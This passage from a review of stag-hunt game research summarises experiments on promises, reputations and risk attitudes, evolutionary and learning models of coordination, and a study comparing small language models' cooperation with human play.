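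Honest messages are not enough to get both players to choose stag either. In the third game, where T < P, players mostly did what they had said, but about half of the messages announced hare. Pairs who agreed on hare kept the agreement in 21 of 22 cases. Each player got 900 points if both chose hare and only 100 more if both chose stag, and many players apparently preferred to use their message to make sure that both chose hare.

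Charness got very different results with T > P. Senders promised to hunt stag 95% of the time, and both partners then hunted it in 282 of 315 cases. The payoff for hunting stag alone made almost no difference, as 90% to 92% of players hunted stag in each of the three games even though the threshold ranged from 0.67 to 0.88.

Charness used a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. In that game, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of those did. People were therefore quite willing to break a written promise when they could earn more by doing so. In the stag hunt, a sender whose partner believed the promise had no reason to break it.

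Charness also tested Farrell's point about order by having senders choose their action before writing the message. The receiver couldn't see the action, so in theory the order shouldn't matter much. But only 47% of players hunted stag, which was not significantly different from play without messages by the strictest statistical test. Of the 95 senders who had chosen hare, 63 claimed to have chosen stag. Results varied a lot between groups of six players, with two groups almost always hunting stag, two soon settling on hare, and two remaining mixed. Devetag and Ortmann cite the experiment as evidence for Aumann, which is fair only for the sessions where senders chose their action first.

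It is not clear why promises failed in Manchester and worked in Barcelona. The payoffs can't be the reason, because Charness repeated the Manchester T > P game with his own method, and both partners hunted stag in 84% of pairs. He suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or that a handwritten promise is more believable than one on a screen. Students in the two cities may also have had different expectations of each other. But two messages worked better than one in Cooper and colleagues' game, where a sender who wanted to play safe had no reason to hide it. When Charness repeated that game with messages from one player, senders announced hare a sixth of the time.

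### Words and records

A player's past behaviour is harder to fake than a promise, but it may be out of date. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared the two at the University of Pittsburgh. Students played ten rounds each of a stag hunt, a snowdrift game and a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair sent a message about what they intended to do. In others, one player saw what their partner had done with someone else in the previous round. In a third set of sessions, players received neither kind of information.

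| Game | Cooperation with no information | With messages | With past actions | Messages that matched the sender's action | Past actions that matched the present one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% | 89% | 80% |
| Snowdrift | 54% | 56% | 63% | 54% | 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 63% | 72% |

Messages worked better than records in the stag hunt but worse in the other two games. The differences in how often players hunted stag were not statistically significant, as there were only three sessions of each kind. But messages did significantly increase how often partners chose the same action, from 51% to 84%.

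This stag hunt was the most favorable case for messages, because T and P were both 55 and a hare hunter gained nothing by lying. Receivers seem to have understood this, since 98% of them hunted stag after a promise of stag. Promises failed in Manchester in a game with T > P. A record might well be more useful than a promise in such a game, but Duffy and Feltovich did not test that case.

When players saw that their partner had hunted hare in the previous round, a surprising 56% still hunted stag. Only 41% of these partners hunted stag this time, and stag was the better choice only if more than 75% did. The players who chose stag therefore earned about 20 points a round less, on average, than they would have by hunting hare. Perhaps they assumed that their partner had hunted hare only because of someone else.

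In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) showed receivers both the sender's record and the sender's promise. Across the same three games, results were on average no better than with only one of them, and often worse. When the promise and the record agreed, players did at least as well as with a single piece of information. When they conflicted, for example because someone who had just defected promised to cooperate, players did about as badly as with no information. In some sessions, receivers could also see what the sender had told the previous partner, which exposed lies. Senders told the truth more often in those sessions.

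### Announcing a taste for risk

People also reveal things about themselves without saying what they will do. In a game of chicken, an old car suggests that its driver has less to lose from a collision. In *Coordination with indirect messages in the stag-hunt game*, Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel (2017) used a mathematical model to ask whether a player could reassure the other by announcing their own attitude to risk.

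In their game, a shared stag is worth 770, a failed hunt 70 and a hare always 570. One player, the sender, can claim to belong to a bold group, a moderately cautious group or a very cautious group. The claim may be false, but the model assumes that the receiver believes it. In the equilibrium they describe, play goes as follows:

1. Bold senders say that they are bold and hunt stag.
2. Moderately cautious senders also say that they are bold, and hunt stag.
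3. Very cautious senders admit that they are very cautious and hunt hare. They could pretend to be bold, but this wouldn't guarantee that the receiver hunts stag, and they prefer a certain 570.
4. The receiver hunts stag with a sender who claims to be bold and hare with one who claims to be very cautious.

Both players therefore choose the same action. Although the moderately cautious senders lie about themselves, their messages are in effect accurate about what they will do.

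The model's results depend mostly on the assumption that receivers believe the message. Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel assume that risk attitudes follow a bell curve based on earlier lottery experiments, with about 30% of people bold, 70% moderately cautious and only 0.3% very cautious. Almost everyone would therefore claim to be bold, and about 70% of those claims would be lies. A receiver who worked this out would learn almost nothing about the sender's taste for risk. The model is more relevant to information that people can't easily fake, such as the lottery results that made players in Büyükboyacı Hanay's experiment more willing to hunt stag with bold partners.

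### Partners with a future together

Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Clark and Sefton (2001) in which some players kept the same partner and others changed partners every round. In the first round, 60% of players with a fixed partner hunted stag, compared with 30% of the others. Nobody had learned anything about their partner by then, so players with a fixed partner must have been thinking about later rounds.

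Players who keep the same partner can use an early stag hunt as a kind of message, which, unlike a promise, puts points at risk. With the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues used, a player whose stag hunt fails earns 800 points less than from hunting hare, while each shared stag earns 200 more. If the failed hunt persuades the partner to hunt stag, four shared stags make up the loss. A player who changes partners every round risks the same loss, but the benefit goes mostly to strangers.

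Players with fixed partners also hunted stag more often over the whole experiment, and their choices mismatched less often. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had found a similar result in 1990 in a game with seven effort levels instead of two actions. Pairs who stayed together reached the best equilibrium, while people who kept changing partners did not.

Larger groups may need to build trust gradually. Devetag and Ortmann report an experiment by Weber using a game in which everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort anyone made. Groups that coordinated well could keep doing so as they grew, provided that they grew slowly and newcomers knew the group's history.

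### Trust that people learn and trust that they bring

People who learn to trust each other in one game might carry that trust into a different game. Duffy and Fehr (2014) tested this in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* with 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in 14 groups of ten. Each round, students played with a random, anonymous partner from their own group. The researchers kept R at 20, P at 10 and S at 0, and changed T to make the game a stag hunt (T = 10 or 15) or a prisoner's dilemma (T = 25 or 30).

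After each round, someone rolled a die, and the sequence ended if it came up six. In theory, this random ending allowed a whole group to cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma, because one defection could set off others and eventually harm the person who started it. After about 30 rounds the game changed, and after about 30 more it changed back. The table gives the rate of cooperation in each stage.

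| Order of games | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Students who had spent 30 rounds defecting against one another began to cooperate as soon as the payoffs changed. In the groups that moved from T = 30 to T = 10, cooperation jumped to 90% in the first round of the stag hunt, and players expected 89% of the others to cooperate. Newcomers to the same game expected almost the same (88%). Although the students were still playing with the same nine people, they evidently blamed the earlier defections on the payoffs rather than on each other.

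The design made it easy to start afresh, because students read in the instructions that the payoffs might change, and the two games appeared in different colours. With T = 10, the threshold is also only 0.5, so a group could lose a good deal of trust and still hunt stag. The harder stag hunt, with T = 15 and a threshold of 0.67, is a better test, and there the earlier game may have had some effect. After the prisoner's dilemma, players expected 58% of the others to hunt stag, compared with 76% among newcomers. Their choices differed less. In the first round, 68% of them hunted stag, compared with 75% of newcomers, and this difference is not significant.

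Duffy and Fehr count two groups in which a bad precedent carried over. One defected in the prisoner's dilemma and then settled on hare in the stag hunt, even though four of its ten members tried hunting stag when the game changed. The other settled on hare in the stag hunt and then defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is not much evidence of a precedent because every group mostly defected in that game. No group carried cooperation over from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

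Other experimenters have found that cooperation can carry over from one game to another. Duffy and Fehr mention that Knez and Camerer saw more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma after people had coordinated well in another game, and that Peysakhovich and Rand found people more generous in one-shot games after a stage that encouraged cooperation. Good experiences may produce some goodwill, but in Duffy and Fehr's prisoner's dilemmas, any goodwill was too weak to keep a group cooperating.

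Experience within a single game strongly affected players' choices. In the first stage, meeting a partner who hunted hare lowered a player's estimated chance of hunting stag in the next round by about 77 percentage points. Groups that started out alike could therefore end up behaving very differently, as at Brown University. In two of the groups that began with the harder stag hunt, seven of the ten members in each hunted stag in the first round, but over the whole stage one group hunted stag 71% of the time and the other 24%.

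When the second group returned to the stag hunt after the prisoner's dilemma, its members expected only 12% of the others to hunt stag, and 40% of the group did so in the first round. In the three other groups that had played the games in this order, 80% hunted stag in that round. All four groups had just spent a stage defecting, so the difference probably came from what each group remembered about the earlier stag hunt.

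## Models and simulations of populations of players

Groups in experiments often drift towards all stag or all hare, but few experiments last long enough to show whether they would stay there. Theorists study this question with models in which many players keep adapting to one another. A model can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce an outcome, but not that people behave as it assumes, so it is important to know which assumption produces each result.

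### Copying what pays

In the replicator dynamic, the most common model of this kind, an action spreads when it earns more than the average. One can picture players who now and then copy someone who is doing better. If partners meet at random and x is the share of stag hunters, the share changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (average payoff of stag − average payoff of hare)

In the stag hunt with R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 2, the difference in payoffs is 5x − 3, so stag hunting spreads if x is above the threshold belief p* = 0.6 and shrinks if x is below it. In the snowdrift game with the same R and P but T = 12 and S = 7, the difference is 2 − 4x, so cooperation spreads when it is rare and shrinks when it is common.

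The table shows the percentage of cooperators if the share moves by one fifth of this rate each round.

| Round | Stag hunt, starting at 65% | Stag hunt, starting at 55% | Snowdrift, starting at 90% | Snowdrift, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 55 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 73 | 45 | 72 | 28 |
| 10 | 88 | 18 | 58 | 42 |
| 15 | 98 | 1 | 53 | 47 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 51 | 49 |

In the stag hunt, two populations whose initial shares of cooperators differ by only 10 percentage points can end up at opposite outcomes, because populations that start on either side of the mixed equilibrium move away from it. In the snowdrift game, populations move towards the mixed equilibrium, so two that start 80 points apart end up with almost the same share of cooperators.

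In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) use this dynamic to predict play in the Barcelona games, always starting from 50% cooperators. From there, stag takes over if T < 5 + S, which is the condition for stag to be risk dominant. But the dynamic doesn't determine the starting share, which must depend on something else, such as what people expect of each other or what they did in the past.

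### Why rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant action

The starting share matters less if players sometimes make mistakes. Suppose twelve people play the same stag hunt, and in each round everyone chooses the best reply to the shares in the previous round, but each player has a 10% chance of picking the other action by accident. If all twelve are hunting stag, five mistakes in one round reduce the share of stag hunters to 58%, and everyone then switches to hare. If all twelve are hunting hare, it takes eight mistakes to switch them to stag. Five or more mistakes happen about once in 230 rounds, and eight or more about once in 290,000, so the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

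With T = 6 and S = 4, the threshold is only 0.2. Three mistakes are enough to move the group from hare to stag, but ten are needed to move it back, so the group nearly always hunts stag.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) proved in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that, as mistakes become rarer, a population playing a symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant one. In the same year, Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion for players who respond to a sample of past choices.

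The result depends on mistakes being equally likely in both directions. If hare hunters tried stag out of curiosity more often than stag hunters tried hare, the population could end up at stag even with a threshold above one half. The "long run" can also be extremely long. With 100 players and a 1% chance of a mistake, about 40 players would have to make mistakes in the same round for the population to leave stag in the first game. The chance of that in any round is less than one in 10^50, so in practice a large group that starts out hunting stag will keep hunting it.

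### Neighbours and signals

In the models so far, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), Skyrms examined what changes when people deal mainly with their neighbours or can send signals. His point about neighbours is easy to check with players in a circle. Each plays the game with T = 8 and S = 2 against the person on either side and adds up the two payoffs.

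If players on a circle choose the best reply to their two neighbours' last choices, hare hunting can spread quickly without 40% of the population making a mistake at once. Someone with one neighbour of each kind gets 12 points from stag and 13 from hare. Two hare hunters side by side therefore keep hunting hare, and the players on either side of them switch to hare, followed by the next players along, until the whole circle hunts hare.

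If players instead copy whoever earned the most among themselves and the people up to two places away, three stag hunters in a row can convert a whole circle of hare hunters. The middle stag hunter earns 20 points, and the nearest hare hunter on each side, who earns 13, sees this and switches. If players could see only the people right next to them, those hare hunters would not see the 20 points, and the three would remain the only stag hunters. Local interaction can therefore help either action, depending on how people learn.

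Signals can get a population that is stuck at hare to switch to stag. Suppose a few newcomers make a gesture that nobody else uses, hunt stag with anyone who makes it too, and hunt hare with everyone else. They get 5 points with the old hare hunters, as everyone does, but 10 with each other, so they spread. A cheat who makes the gesture and then hunts hare gets only 8 points from a newcomer, so cheating doesn't spread, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 12. Aumann's objection to promises doesn't apply here, because nobody has to work out why a partner is making the gesture. But the gesture must be new, because if hare hunters already made it often, newcomers would keep hunting stag alone and getting 2 points.

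### Populations with different attitudes to risk

Attitudes to risk change the threshold, so they can also change where a population ends up. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, studied players who all share one attitude and occasionally make mistakes. These players value a gamble at

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × payoff))

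where a positive β means that they like risk and a negative β that they dislike it. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that every stag hunt in which hare has the better worst case has a cut-off for β. In a large enough population, stag prevails in the long run above the cut-off and hare below it.

In the game with T = 8 and S = 2, the cut-off for β is about 0.07 if each player makes mistakes at a fixed rate. A player with that β values an even chance of 2 or 10 points at about 6.6 points, instead of the average of 6. So a mild taste for risk would reverse the long-run prediction if everyone shared it.

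People differ in their attitudes to risk, however. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) showed that a population with two such attitudes can settle into a state where some players hunt stag and the rest hunt hare. In the paper's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a failed hunt 0, and a hare 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise. Of 100 players, 30 like risk and hunt stag if at least 2% of the population does, while 70 dislike risk and need about 88%. If the 30 hunt stag and the 70 hunt hare, nobody wants to switch.

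Going from all hare to this split takes only 3 mistakes, and going back takes 28. Going from all stag to the split takes 13, and going back takes 58. In the long run, the population therefore stays split, although every player would be better off if all hunted stag. The average payoff is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 that everyone would get by hunting hare.

A large population can settle on such a split only if the two groups' thresholds differ by more than one half. Risk attitudes alone seem unlikely to produce so large a gap. The bold players in the example would turn down a guaranteed 3.6 points for an even chance of 4 or nothing, but most people in Neumann and Vogt's lotteries had similar thresholds. A lasting split seems more plausible between players like the Barcelona optimists and pessimists, who follow a fixed rule whatever other people do.

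The same paper considers a planner who can change some players' attitudes, which is more realistic for artificial agents than for people. If everyone starts out neutral towards risk in this game, making a few of them bold changes nothing. Making between about 4% and a third of them bold splits the population and lowers the average payoff. Everyone ends up hunting stag only if more than a third are made bold, and making the bold players even bolder doesn't lower that threshold.

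### Slow learners and small samples

Players in these models know the payoffs. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates pairs who don't, and who start by choosing at random. A hare is worth 1 point whatever the partner does, a failed stag hunt nothing, and a shared stag, in the main comparison, 4. If an agent chose an action with probability p in round N, that probability then rises by

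α(1 − p) × (total points earned from that action so far) / (4N)

where α is the speed of learning. The fastest learners, with α = 1, ended up hunting stag in about half of the runs. When both agents learned at a tenth of that speed, the figure was about 90%. Mistakes also helped, most of all when both agents did the opposite of what they intended 20% to 30% of the time.

This happens because the learning rule strengthens any action that has earned a reward. Hunting hare always earns one, so doing it in the first round raises a fast learner's probability of hunting hare from 50% to 62.5%. Hunting stag earns a reward only if both agents do it in the same round, which at the start happens a quarter of the time. Slow learners are less likely to settle on hare before they hunt stag together.

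The paper describes the fastest learners as perfectly rational, but they are merely quick to repeat whatever has worked, so their results don't show that clever players do worse. In this game, stag is worth choosing if the partner is more than 25% likely to choose it. A player who knew the payoffs and thought the partner equally likely to choose either option would therefore choose stag at once.

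The paper compares the simulation with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people, who weren't told the payoffs either, moved across a screen towards a stag or a hare. Both reached the stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds, both took the hare in 27%, and they split up in 17%. This only weakly supports the model, because the players, unlike the simulated agents, could watch each other move and follow their partner's lead.

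Das Bairagya and Chakraborty also find an advantage in limited reasoning. Their players imagine trying each action once, against a partner drawn at random according to their beliefs about others, and pick the action that did better. A population of such players resists invasion by players who calculate average payoffs correctly. The model assumes that people would rather be cheated than be known as cheats, so it uses the altered game in which R > P > S > T.

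That alteration produces the result. In the altered game, if a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability x, cooperating wins the imagined comparison with probability x + x(1 − x). This is more than x unless x is 0 or 1, so cooperation keeps growing. In an ordinary stag hunt, the probability is x, so sampling once tends neither to raise nor to lower cooperation.

### Altruists whom everyone can recognise

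Salahshour and Couzin simulate how concern for others evolves. Each of 10,000 agents values its partner's points with a weight δ, and each pair plays an equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted by these weights. Agents who earn more actual points have more offspring, who inherit δ except for rare random changes. Everyone starts out selfish, but in the stag hunt, the agents that take over are altruistic enough to hunt stag whatever their partner does.

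Altruists succeed because agents in the model know each other's δ. A selfish agent who meets an altruist can be certain that its partner will hunt stag, so it hunts stag too. Two selfish agents have no such certainty, and in the model they play the mixed equilibrium. With T = 8 and S = 2, an altruist earns 10 points with any partner, while two selfish agents average 6.8 each when they meet.

If nobody could recognise altruists, one born among hare hunters would get 2 points a game while the others got about 5, and would probably leave few descendants. Salahshour and Couzin suggest that small groups and reputations could make altruism visible. In the snowdrift game, known altruists have less of an advantage because selfish partners exploit them. Altruism therefore settles near the lowest level at which an agent always cooperates.

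### Loss-averse agents

Players who feel losses more than gains might be expected to avoid the stag. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated such players using prospect theory, in which people judge results against a reference point and weigh losses more than equal gains. These loss-averse agents, which weighed losses 2.25 times as much, represented humans, while agents that maximized average points represented AI systems. A shared stag was worth 3 points, a failed hunt 0, and a hare 2 if the partner hunted stag and 1 otherwise. Hunting stag therefore gave more points on average when the partner's chance of hunting stag was above the threshold of one half.

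Most pairings ended up hunting stag. When agents had no memory of earlier rounds, the pairs that always settled on hare were those in which neither agent was loss averse. But the loss-averse learners also tracked what their partner tended to do, and the others did not, so this doesn't show that loss aversion helps people coordinate. When Waldner and colleagues checked how often loss-averse preferences changed an agent's choice in the stag hunt, the highest average was about 0.4%.

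Some of the loss-averse agents knew the payoffs from the start, and these hunted stag for a simpler reason. The program made them assume that the partner would make the best reply to whatever they chose, as if the partner could see their choice first. They therefore compared both players hunting stag, worth 3, with both hunting hare, worth 1, and never considered hunting stag alone. The assumption removes the uncertainty about the partner that makes the stag hunt difficult, so these agents can't show how loss-averse people would deal with it.

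### Language models in the Barcelona games

The agents in all these simulations follow rules that a researcher wrote. Cera Palatsi and colleagues instead gave the Barcelona games to three language models, programs that generate text in response to a prompt. They ran each model 20 times on each of the 121 payoff tables and compared the average cooperation rates with those of the festival visitors.

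| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama matched the human pattern more closely than the other two models or the equilibrium predictions did. Qwen mostly followed those predictions, which meant choosing the risk-dominant action in the stag hunt. Mistral cooperated mainly when T was no larger than R, much like the Barcelona optimists. All three models were small even by 2025 standards, and their choices are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would play.

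When the researchers asked for a one-word answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. Its choices matched the visitors' only after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and had Qwen reject answers with logical errors. The researchers also worded the prompts to maximize cooperation in harmony games where S is at least as large as T. This is reasonable, since cooperating is the better choice there whatever the partner does. But people also cooperated most in those games, so the tuning may have made Llama look more human.

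The models' instructions also differed from the people's. The researchers wrote "other player" instead of "opponent", because game-theory terms led the models to rely on familiar scenarios instead of the payoffs. They also promised €10 a point instead of raffle tickets, to make the value of points clearer. At first, the models often defected as if the aim were to beat the other player, even in harmony games, where this lost them points, so the researchers added a statement that only a player's own points counted. The festival visitors' instructions usually said "opponent" and did not include this statement. Llama's choices therefore resembled those of people who may have seen the games as more competitive than its prompt presented them.

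Matching people's average choices doesn't show that a model produces them in the same way people do. Three in ten visitors played like the envious type, but a model could produce a similar average without containing anything like separate types. Predicting how people will play new games is a better test. Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran Llama on 320 new payoff tables and publicly registered the predictions, but had not tested them on people when the paper appeared.

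Some of the new games would clearly distinguish the two kinds of prediction. With T = 3 and S = 2, for example, a player who hunts hare alone does worse than one whose partner also hunts hare, and stag is worth choosing if the partner is at least 30% likely to choose it. The equilibrium method predicts that everyone hunts stag in such games, whereas Llama's choices were close to random.
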